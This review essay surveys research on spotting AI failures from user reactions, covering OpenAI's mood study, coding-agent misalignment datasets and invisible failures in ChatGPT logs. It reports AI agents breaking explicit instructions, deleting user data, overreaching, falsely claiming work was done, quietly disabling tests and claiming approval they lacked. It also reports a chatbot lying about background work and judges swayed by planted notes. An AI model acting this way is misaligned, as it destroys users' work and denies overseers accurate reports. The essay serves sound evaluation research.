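The simplest measure of similarity divides the number of words that two requests share by the number of different words in the two combined. "I need an appointment on Saturday" and "Saturday, please" contain seven different words and share one, so they score 1/7, or 0.14. "Do you have anything at the weekend?" shares no words with either and scores 0. Newer methods use a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so these methods are much more likely to connect "Saturday" with "the weekend".

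Similar wording alone produces false alarms. *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) includes two Alexa conversations that show this. One user said "Open the blinds", then "Open the blind", and then "Open the right blind", which worked. Another asked how far away Twin Lakes, Iowa, was, and then asked the same about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake. The second user's requests are worded almost identically, but each is a new question.

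The Amazon team therefore built a model that reads the whole session, including Alexa's answers and the time between requests. It looks for a later request that rephrases an earlier one and gets a satisfactory response. The team tested it on 5,463 sessions in which human annotators had found a rephrasing that an older Amazon method had missed. Amazon published ranges instead of exact scores, but the ranges imply that the new model picked out the right request in roughly 67% to 73% of sessions. The best method that compared requests only in pairs did so in 40% to 45%. Every session in the test contained a rephrasing, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

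It is harder to tell whether the agent's answer was any good. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) used the similarity between a customer's request and the agent's answer to judge this. If the similarity was below 0.8, the researchers assumed that the agent had misunderstood; otherwise, they assumed that it had understood but the customer disliked the answer. This rule could easily misjudge a mistake such as a garage's agent offering Thursday at ten to a customer who asked for Saturday, because the offer closely resembles a correct answer.

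*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists better clues from Alexa. Users may interrupt or begin with "no" or "I said", and Alexa may reply that it doesn't know. Like the method that corrected "maj and dragons", the paper's method learns from rephrasings that worked. It would learn nothing from the woman at the garage, because none of her requests worked.

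People also repeat themselves to narrow down a request. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) gives the example of a customer who asks when a delivery is coming, gets no answer and asks again in slightly different words. The detector rightly gave both turns a defect score of 0.99, but it struggled to distinguish such cases from ones where customers were adding conditions to a search that was going well.

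*SCOPE* (2026) addresses this with written rules for a language model that decides whether a user raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A message counts if it adds urgency or reports that a suggested fix didn't work, but not if it introduces a new requirement that changes the request. The rules are sensible, but the garage call is still open to argument under them, since "the weekend" includes Sunday.

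Some repeated requests are ambiguous to any reader. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for another 20 creative summer-camp themes, then writes "give me 20 more". The researchers' classifier treated this as another attempt after an unsatisfactory answer, but the user may equally have liked the previous 20.

### When users label their own dissatisfaction

Outside annotators can label only the frustration they can perceive, and they look for the same signs as the software. Detectors may therefore match annotators' labels well but still be poor at identifying what users felt.

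Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this with 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. Each detector ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow a dissatisfying reply, and its score was roughly its precision averaged down the list. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than those in the 2024 study, reached only 26%.

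Reading the user's message helped less than one would expect. A small trained model scored 33% when it read the user's message and 32% when it read only the ChatGPT reply before it. The message helped GPT-5.1 more, raising its score from 20% to 26%. The dataset is small and the scores varied between random splits, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain, but all of them were far from reliable. One user asked for ten more uses for a brick, got them, and wrote "5 more", although the user had marked the ten as unsatisfactory.

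People also have different standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5, taken from Chinese conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and study. AI judges tried to identify the replies rated 3 or below without seeing what the user wrote next. Judges with no information about the user had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.30. Giving them a summary of how that user had rated earlier conversations raised the score to 0.37. Most of these tests used a small model, but replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini on a subset of 20 users improved the score only from 0.41 to 0.42.

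Scores from staged conversations can't replace tests on real ones. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) describe an Amazon system whose detector combines thumbs-down ratings, corrections, repetition and negative sentiment, which is a reasonable design. They couldn't publish the company's real data, so they evaluated the system on 60 synthetic conversations with a dissatisfied user and 15 without a failure. Real users behave differently from staged ones. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared the calls they studied with EmoWOZ, a set of dialogues recorded mostly under laboratory conditions. Their callers repeated themselves about four times as often and frequently asked for a human, which people in EmoWOZ almost never did.

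### Sarcasm, friendly swearing, dialect and other languages

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues did not score sarcasm, friendly swearing or dialect separately, so we can only infer their likely effects from how the methods work. Keyword lists and sentiment classifiers that read one message at a time should miss sarcasm such as "Great, thanks a lot". A language model can at least take into account that the user's three earlier requests were ignored. A list of swear words would wrongly flag friendly swearing such as "Holy shit, it works", but the list in the study flagged only one conversation, which is too few to estimate how often this would happen.

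Dialect can cause software to miss frustration or to detect hostility that isn't there. A British user who writes "you're having a laugh" is expressing disbelief, but a classifier could mistake it for cheerfulness. In other dialects, a blunt phrase that is ordinary among friends may look hostile. Discounting swearing or bluntness from people who always write that way won't help with first-time users, because there is no record of how they usually write.

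A human listener would settle many of these cases by tone of voice, but current voice models make little use of it. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. Seven detected strong, acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words expressed it too. The recordings were synthetic English speech, and real callers may sound different. Still, such a model might not learn much more from a recording of the woman's "thanks a lot" than from the transcript.

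Methods that work in English may not carry over to other languages. Saito and colleagues found that some detectors improved considerably in English when they also received the user's previous message, because a change of style can reveal annoyance. The improvement did not appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but those samples were tiny, with only six conversations in Spanish. The detector missed a dissatisfied Polish user who retyped almost the same request to calculate election seats, possibly because the user had left out the accents. A Japanese user did not mark a reply as dissatisfying despite telling ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme, which looks like clear pushback.

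## Worsening mood and rule violations in ChatGPT conversations

Detecting users' bad moods helps a company only if those moods point to faults in its model. Sheahan's early 2026 study at OpenAI is the most direct test of this so far. OpenAI had language models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then checked how often ChatGPT had broken the company's rules in those conversations.

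### From a worsening mood to a diagnosis

The AI judges were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They looked for sentiment deterioration, which means that the user's expressed mood worsens during a conversation. For example, someone asking for advice about a difficult situation might sound more discouraged after every answer without ever complaining about ChatGPT.

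When a judge found such a conversation, it assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything that might have caused the change. It explained what went wrong, quoted the supporting passages, described the apparent effect on the user, and scored the problem's severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the worst). The models then grouped these diagnoses into clusters to show which problems recurred. The judges had no list of faults to look for, so they could find problems that OpenAI had not thought to test for.

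The rules come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It covers honesty, risky requests, tone and conflicting instructions, so a "violation" can be anything from lying to the user to padding an answer. The *Model Spec* says that the models in use don't yet fully follow it.

Following the Spec can also annoy people. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, give the example of a developer who sets up a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku. When a user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from, the model should write only one, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. Writing three would please the user but break the rules.

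Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a Model Spec violation. In some, the user described the problem outright, and in others only a change of tone hinted at it. In a few, the user seemed not to have noticed anything wrong.

### Four of the published cases

One of the seven cases in the post is the user who waited for hours while ChatGPT promised to work in the background. ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not do the work, and the judge recognized that the promises were false by comparing them with this admission. This was a clear violation of the Spec's rule against lying.

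In another case, a user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently gave the magnitude and location of a much weaker earthquake elsewhere. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT repeated it each time and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge noticed that the sources were out of date and didn't fit the user's description. It also faulted ChatGPT for never asking when and where the user had felt the shaking.

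ChatGPT violated the Spec when it wrote the Excel macro that deleted whole rows, because it should have stated its assumption or asked what the user meant. The violation was minor, but the user lost all the data. A count of violations records how badly a reply breaks the rules but not how much damage it does.

In the gift-card case, ChatGPT warned the user against asking for money, then wrote the message anyway. The judge identified this reversal and the combination of romance and money. But the system had selected the conversation only by luck, because the user's draft contained pleading. Sheahan classes the case as probable misuse by the user and says it was likely not a Spec violation. The case suggests the judge is capable, but it is weak evidence that mood is a useful signal, since a capable judge will find some problems in any large set of conversations, however they were chosen.

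### Which models can judge

OpenAI also tested the judges. The test set mixed real conversations with ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it contained more problems than normal traffic. Human experts rated the severity of each problem. GPT-5 matched their ratings better than o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score, mainly because it found more of the real problems. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less than using a more capable one. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this work.

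As a further check, the judges compared versions of ChatGPT and rated GPT-5.1 as more honest, more correct and better at following instructions than GPT-5. This matched OpenAI's internal tests and comments on social media. The internal tests are the better comparison. The match with social media is weak evidence, because a judge that merely repeated users' complaints would also produce it.

### What else could produce the doubling

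Sheahan reports the ratio but not the rates behind it, so readers can't tell what share of the flagged conversations contained a violation. Guo and Wolfe do give rates for individual models, with GPT-4o following the Spec on 72% of 596 test prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, though, because the prompts don't reflect what people really ask.

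Conversation length alone could roughly double the violation rate. Suppose every reply has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, whatever the user's mood. A conversation with ten replies then has a 9.6% chance of containing a violation, and one with twenty replies has an 18.2% chance. Users also have more time to become annoyed in long conversations. If the conversations in which mood worsened were typically twice as long as the others, their violation rate would be nearly twice as high, even if mood had no connection to violations. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it adjusted for length.

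The topic could have a similar effect. People who talk about a divorce or an illness may grow sadder as they go on, and the Spec contains more guidance on sensitive subjects like these than on everyday ones such as recipes.

The biggest problem may be how violations were judged. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI identified violations in conversations where the user's mood didn't worsen, or whether the judges could see users' reactions. If they could, they may have looked harder for a violation when the user was angry, or accepted weaker evidence of one. The reasoning would then be circular, because users' anger would have influenced the judgments that seem to show anger is a sign of violations.

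A small bias in the judge could make violations look more common when users are upset. Suppose 5% of conversations contain a violation, whether or not the user is upset. If the judge wrongly flags one in twenty clean conversations, but only when the user is upset, the measured rate would be almost 10% for upset users and 5% for the others.

AI judges do seem this suggestible. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a record of an AI agent's work and tools to check the result. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived. The researchers then ran the judge again with one added sentence, which falsely stated that an expert had already reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed the 200 rows but failed the agent.

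Across four judges and five sets of tasks, false notes of this kind overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. A false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success on four of the five sets. In most errors by the two Claude judges, as in the database example, the model investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

An angry ChatGPT user has less authority than an expert reviewer. The note also had only about half as much influence when it appeared in the middle of the record, roughly where a user's complaint would be. But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten, twice the bias needed in the example above.

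Some evidence also suggests that a judge resists objections better than the model that receives them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then confronted them with a different answer. The models accepted the other answer more often when a user gave it as a follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. A judge reading a finished transcript is closer to the side-by-side case, but it still reads the user's objection, and nobody in the transcript argues that the user is being unfair.

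### Grading the replies without the reactions

To find out how much the judges' bias matters, OpenAI could have them grade ChatGPT's replies without seeing how the user reacted. It would compare conversations in which the mood worsened with others on similar topics. Each conversation in the first group would end just before the first sign of displeasure, and its counterpart would end after the same number of replies, which would also deal with the problem of length. If violations were still twice as common in the first group, the effect of the user's anger on the judges could not explain the difference.

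Judging the same replies again with the users' reactions restored would show how often those reactions change the verdict, but not whether the new verdicts are better. To test that, researchers could add angry messages to replies that experts had found faultless and count how many the judge then marks as faulty.

Human raters often change their scores when they see the reaction to a reply. In *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), four researchers scored 120 replies from 1 to 5, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the next message included. Seeing the next message lowered the score in 35.0% of cases and raised it in 18.6%. It also made the raters agree with one another more, and Eskenazi and colleagues concluded that judges should see the reaction.

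More agreement about whether a user is satisfied doesn't make raters better judges of whether a reply was right, as one of the paper's own examples suggests. A user asks how hard a climb is, and the reply says it is very difficult because there are few handholds or footholds. Raters gave this reply a 5. After the user changed the subject, the score fell to 3, although the answer was as good as before. The second time, the instructions instead asked whether the reply satisfied the user.

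Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, ran nearly the same comparison on 100 film-recommendation dialogues, with crowdworkers and a language model as raters. Both gave different ratings when they could see the user's next message. Some of those changes were clearly correct. For example, a rater could not know that a recommendation wasn't useful before seeing the user reply "I have already watched that".

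Hiding the reactions therefore discards evidence. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much an AI judge misses without them. The researchers had a model introduce small but serious errors into good answers, such as changing a command that deleted inactive users from a database so that it deleted all users. Two models, one large and one small, then tried to repair the answers, with and without feedback describing what was wrong. For the cases where only the repair made with feedback worked, the researchers asked a strong AI judge to choose the better answer without seeing the feedback. It chose the working repair 55% of the time when the large model had made the repairs and 81% when the small one had.

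The judge did worse on real conversations, at 34% and 54%. It could declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Both figures are less reliable, because another AI judge decided which repairs had worked, and that judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real data.

The Excel macro is the same kind of fault, and Sheahan says it would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint. If such faults are more common in conversations where people get upset, hiding the reactions will make the ratio look too small, while showing them may make it look too large. Publishing both figures would at least give a range. Human experts could check the facts in the conversations where the two verdicts differ.

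### Chirpy Cardinal, 2019–2020

Researchers did grade replies blind in an earlier study of a far weaker system. Chirpy Cardinal was a voice chatbot that a Stanford team entered in an Amazon competition. It talked to Alexa customers in the United States between December 2019 and June 2020. A version of GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, generated the graded replies. Its error rates are only of historical interest, but the study's design is still useful.

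See and Manning had one annotator examine 100 random replies without seeing what the user said next. The annotator found errors in 53 of them, but only 8 of those drew immediate dissatisfaction. The researchers defined dissatisfaction broadly enough to include asking what the bot meant or telling it to stop.

The annotator also graded the replies that came before each of eight kinds of dissatisfaction, again blind, so unlike in OpenAI's result, the user's reaction can't have influenced the grading. For six kinds, including criticism and attempts to change the subject, the paper's coefficients imply that the odds of that reaction were roughly twice as high after an error, controlling for unclear speech and earlier dissatisfaction. This resembles OpenAI's result, though less closely than the doubled odds suggest, because errors were so common. If half of all replies contain an error, doubling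 the odds means that only two thirds of the replies before dissatisfaction contain one.

The link between obscene or offensive messages and Chirpy Cardinal's errors was too weak to distinguish from chance, so counting such messages would have been a bad way to find the errors.

The blind annotator probably missed some real errors here too. Of the complaints that the bot was repeating itself, 28% followed a reply in which the annotator had found nothing wrong. See and Manning suggest that the bot may have said the same thing in a part of the conversation that the annotator didn't have.

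Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to get a reply that ignored what they had just said. So some violations in the ChatGPT study may have followed the worsening mood and been partly caused by it. Ending the analysis of each conversation at the first sign of displeasure would exclude those violations too.

The Stanford researchers also trained a model to predict, from the conversation so far and the bot's latest reply, whether the user would be dissatisfied. Its predictions were correlated with earlier dissatisfaction (0.26) but hardly at all with the bot's errors (0.02). Dissatisfaction is easier for software to recognise than errors are, and the model had learned to rely on it. An AI judge reading an angry conversation could likewise rely on the user's anger rather than the bot's errors.

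### Mood as a guide to the search

OpenAI used sentiment only to choose which conversations to examine more closely, and Sheahan stresses that it was not "a goal or optimization target". Another reason to start from users' reactions, according to the post, is that they can expose harm where the Spec gives little guidance.

One of the post's cases shows the danger of making good moods the goal, though the post doesn't argue this at length. A user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT kept supplying stronger tactics. The system flagged the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. ChatGPT broke a rule against negativity toward individuals, which protects the girl even though she wasn't in the conversation. Training a model to keep its users cheerful would not train it to consider her.

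See and Manning decided against using sentiment to improve Chirpy Cardinal because people sometimes need to express negative emotions, and the sentiment classifiers of the time tended not to distinguish unhappiness with the conversation from unhappiness about something else. For example, someone describing the death of a pet may sound increasingly sad even when the chatbot is responding well. OpenAI's judges are better suited to such cases because they also assess whether ChatGPT caused the change in mood.

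### Later work

As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's mood comparison. Saito and colleagues compared their detectors with users' own reports of dissatisfaction, but did not check whether those users had encountered rule violations.

Later work from OpenAI comes closer. Williams and colleagues, including Sheahan, measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their graders labelled only the last reply in each excerpt, so they could see any earlier complaints but not the user's response to that reply. The paper doesn't divide its results by mood. OpenAI could do so by looking up the user's next message wherever there was one, which would provide most of the missing check.

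## Pushback from developers who use coding agents

A developer's complaint about a coding agent is usually easier to check than a ChatGPT user's frustration. Developers often give explicit instructions, such as which files to leave alone. The log shows which files the agent edited and which commands it ran, so a reader can compare the developer's request with what the agent did and what it claimed to have done. Developers can also stop or correct the agent while it works, which links many complaints to a particular action.

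Most of an agent's actions get no direct reaction from anyone, though, because agents do a lot between messages. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, counted 761 million model calls in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, or about 59 per session, while users wrote only occasionally.

### Misalignment in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues combined two public collections of coding sessions. SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, mostly from code editors. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers in this second collection ran their agents from the command line, where people tend to give agents larger jobs.

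The researchers had GPT-5.4 look for places where the developer visibly objected to what the agent did. The model read each session as a whole, because an objection in message 8 may refer to an instruction in message 3. For each suspected breakdown, it wrote a description and quoted the supporting messages.

This produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. The researchers inspected 100 and found that the model sometimes flagged an agent when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. It also flagged work as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the log. So they had GPT-5.4 recheck every candidate, looking only at whether the quotations supported the claim, and kept the 16,118 (54%) that passed. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Other projects that use an AI judge to look for faults will probably get a similar proportion of false positives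 from a single pass.

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one episode can take several forms.

| Form | What the agent does | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread intent | Misinterprets the request | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misstates the status of its work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
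| Faulty implementation | Writes incorrect code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstands the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Overreach | Does more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Execution error | Runs a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

These percentages are shares of the episodes, so they don't mean that agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of sessions. "Constraint violation" covers much more than dangerous behaviour. It includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, as well as agents that ran destructive commands without permission.

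### False reports and unauthorised actions

In one session, a developer asked the agent to check, item by item, whether a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. In most of the false reports, the agent likewise presented unfinished or unchecked work as done.

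An agent that wrongly says it has finished may be deceiving the developer or may simply not have checked. The annotating model could not determine the cause of about 48% of the false reports. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. It describes agents that claimed approval they had not received, and others that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

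Agents often overreached in response to a question. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed the landscape format was a mistake and changed the document's proportions, although the developer wanted every slide in landscape. In other sessions, agents treated a small task as permission to add infrastructure nobody had requested.

The constraint violations included the worst unauthorised actions. In one case, an agent helping to set up passwordless login repeatedly changed a cloud configuration in ways that recreated the store of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the next change would have deleted the accounts again. The developer's messages were full of obscenities, but they also explained what had gone wrong. Tang and colleagues left the swearing in because they consider the intensity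 of pushback a signal of severity. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether angrier messages followed worse faults.

Serious damage was rare. In 90.5% of episodes, the misalignment only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and in 8.4% it caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in five of those the damage reached systems outside the project. These shares are approximate, because the annotating model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

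Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. Of those, 91% required explicit pushback from the developer, and agents corrected themselves in only 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. They may be right, but their figures can't establish this because they counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to, which excludes mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained.

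Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so neither problem necessarily became more common. The rise in the share of constraint violations was statistically significant both in code editors and at the command line. The evidence for false reports is weaker, because the rise in their share was not statistically significant in either setting when the researchers analysed each separately. Command-line sessions, where false reports are a larger share of episodes, became more common in the later months, which may explain part of the overall rise in false reports' share.

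### Silent rejections and Meta's two-step method

Tang and colleagues' count leaves out silent rejections and unnoticed faults. The September 2026 edition of SWE-chat, which has almost 18,000 sessions, tracks what happened to the code as well as the conversation, so it gives some evidence of both. Baumann and colleagues found that developers deleted about 30% of the lines written by agents before saving the work to the project's history. Some of those deletions followed a complaint, but a study of messages alone would miss the rest.

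SWE-chat also contains faults that developers seem to have missed. Baumann and colleagues scanned each saved change with Semgrep, a program that looks for known security weaknesses. Changes in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it. Yet developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session.

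*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta used complaints about the company's coding tool to find faults in sessions where nobody had complained. The tool has "Like" and "Dislike" buttons, and the researchers read hundreds of disliked sessions and sorted the problems into categories. They then instructed language models to recognise each category and ran these classifiers on 42,920 sessions from five weeks of use, chosen at random regardless of rating.

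The classifiers found misbehaviour in 29.2% of sessions. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0%, repeatedly misused its tools in 14.0%, made changes nobody had asked for in 6.6%, and got stuck in a loop in 5.2%. Some sessions had more than one problem.

Disliked sessions alone can't show how common a fault is, because people who click "Dislike" are not a random sample of users. A random sample can show this, but only after someone has decided what to look for. With Meta's method, one user's complaint helps find the same fault in the sessions of users who said nothing. The result still depends on the classifiers, and Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of each classifier's detections to be correct. If exactly 80% of all detections were correct, the classifiers found real misbehaviour in about 23% of sessions and missed an unknown number of other cases.

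Meta's method can't find a kind of fault that no user noticed, because its categories come only from sessions that users disliked. Wink has no category for false reports of success, although these made up 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. Meta's engineers may have counted such reports as failures to follow instructions, or users may rarely have disliked a session that appeared to have succeeded.

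Counting each fault separately also makes it easier to compare models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions and got stuck in infinite loops in 2.2%. For Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, instruction failures fell to 13.2% of sessions, but infinite loops rose to 3.6%. A company that tracked only total complaints could have missed the increase in loops.

### Failure or refinement

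In the SWE-chat sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code, developers objected in 50.2% of turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and pushing back after it had finished in 45.7%. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of all SWE-chat sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Developers may have corrected many mistakes until the result was good, or they may have been refining requests that the agent had carried out correctly.

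Baumann and colleagues' definition of pushback includes changes of mind as well as corrections of the agent's mistakes. They instructed their classifier to count a change in requirements as a correction, for example when a user writes "on second thought, skip the tests". If the developer had originally asked for tests, the agent did nothing wrong by writing them. Work on the visual design of web pages and apps had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%, perhaps because people often don't know how a page should look until they see a version they dislike.

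The 45.7% figure is also uncertain because the classifier agreed with human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 67%, if they were all misses. Both kinds of error are likely, so the true rate is probably well inside that range.

The success scores aren't ideal for comparison either. The judge was instructed to mark a session down if the user repeated corrections or showed frustration, so the scores already reflect some pushback. SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 59.

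Tang and colleagues' stricter method found far fewer problems, about 5 episodes per 100 user messages at the command line and 13 in code editors. SWE-chat's pushback rate is roughly nine times the command-line figure. Some of the gap may arise because the studies cover different periods, one episode can provoke several objections, and Tang and colleagues preferred missing a case to including a doubtful one. These differences probably don't explain a gap that large, so many of the messages in SWE-chat's count are likely to be refinements.

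Pushback indicates a failure if the developer had already stated the requirement, or if the agent could reasonably have inferred it or asked about it. A new requirement doesn't make the earlier work a failure. Ambiguous requests are harder to judge. One developer asked whether a website could "paginate". The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent's reading was possible, but a short question would have avoided the problem. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

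Experiments with simulated users can separate corrections from new requirements. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a language model played a developer who started with incomplete instructions and revealed the rest gradually. The strongest coding models solved about half as many tasks as when they received full instructions at the start. Some of the pushback in real sessions may therefore result from developers giving their instructions gradually.

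*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models work with a simulated user to redo 109 tasks from real sessions. The researchers counted each message that called the work wrong or incomplete as one correction and each hint of doubt as a fifth of one, and excluded new requests and neutral questions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and received an average of 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and received 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92, so corrections tracked failure closely when counted separately from other messages. Some of this relationship is unsurprising, because the researchers built the simulated user to step in when the agent's progress required it.

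In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 real sessions with a simulated user, telling one agent to repeat the actions that had drawn pushback and another to avoid them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. However, agents scored higher for needing fewer messages from the user as well as for completing the work, so an agent that provoked fewer objections could win without writing better code.

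Meta tested Wink with real users for 15 days. In a randomly chosen half of the traffic, Wink monitored the agents and sent an agent a hidden reminder when it detected misbehaviour. Engineers in that half intervened 4.2% less often per session, which is good evidence that some interventions are responses to failures. In a separate trial, the reminders cut the rate of detected misbehaviour by nearly a fifth, from 18.6% to 15.1% of checks. If engineers intervened mainly because of these kinds of misbehaviour, their interventions should have fallen by more than 4.2%. Many interventions probably had other causes, although some reminders may have arrived too late to prevent an intervention.

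Interruptions can also be part of good supervision. In SWE-chat, finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Those developers stopped the agent before it changed any code, so they may have prevented a failure or changed their minds.

How often people interrupt also depends on their experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise the agent, because new users are more likely to approve each action in advance. As with hostility, a change in the mix of users could cause a false alarm. If experienced users' share of turns grew from 20% to 60%, the interruption rate would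 rise from 5.8% to 7.4% even if the agent had not changed.

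## Failures that users do not complain about

Counting complaints misses every failure that nobody complained about. To find those failures, somebody has to read conversations in which the user never objected and judge whether the answers were good.

One such conversation comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish them. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore and, when the user followed up, said it had 348 homicides. The user asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave a figure of 492. When the user then asked which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT named Chicago without acknowledging that it had first said Baltimore. The conversation ended there.

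In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible when something goes wrong but the user gives no overt sign of it. In the March 2026 version, they analysed 168,563 WildChat conversations and found failures in 29,640 of them, or about 18%. Of those failures, 78% were invisible. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the failure rate describes models that are long out of date.

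### What counts as invisible

Overt signs include complaints, explicit corrections and negative sentiment, but not leaving without a word. The user in the example asked nearly the same question twice, and software that looks for rephrasing might have caught that. So "invisible" here means invisible to someone who looks only for complaints, and other methods could find some of these failures.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, and one conversation can fit several. The homicide conversation, for example, fits both the "confidence trap" and "contradiction unravel" patterns.

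| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user abruptly leaves without getting what they wanted |
| Silent mismatch | The model pursues a different goal from the user's, plausibly enough that nobody objects |
| Confidence trap | The model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user asked for |
| Death spiral | The conversation repeats itself without making progress |
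| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts itself |
| Partial recovery | The model corrects an earlier failure, but only in part |
| Mystery failure | Nothing in the conversation indicates what kind of failure it was |

The walkaway, in which a user leaves without complaint after a bad answer, is the most common pattern and the hardest to interpret. Satisfied users also stop typing when they have what they need, so the log looks the same in both cases. Annotators therefore count an ending as a walkaway only if they think the answer was bad.

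### How far to trust the annotator

The annotator was an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the March version. It tagged each conversation with signals such as false confidence, self-contradiction or user frustration, and the patterns were built from those tags. As a check, Potts and Sudhof repeated the work with two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of patterns, but GPT-5.2 produced far more mystery failures. They attribute this to GPT-5.2 tagging fewer signals.

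A later revision of the paper shows how much the failure rate depends on the method. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to annotate 100,000 WildChat conversations, none of them tagged as adversarial or explicit. It found failures in 63% of them, compared with 18% in the earlier version, which drew on the same collection. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. The invisible share hardly changed, but the failure rate changed so much that it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed its users.

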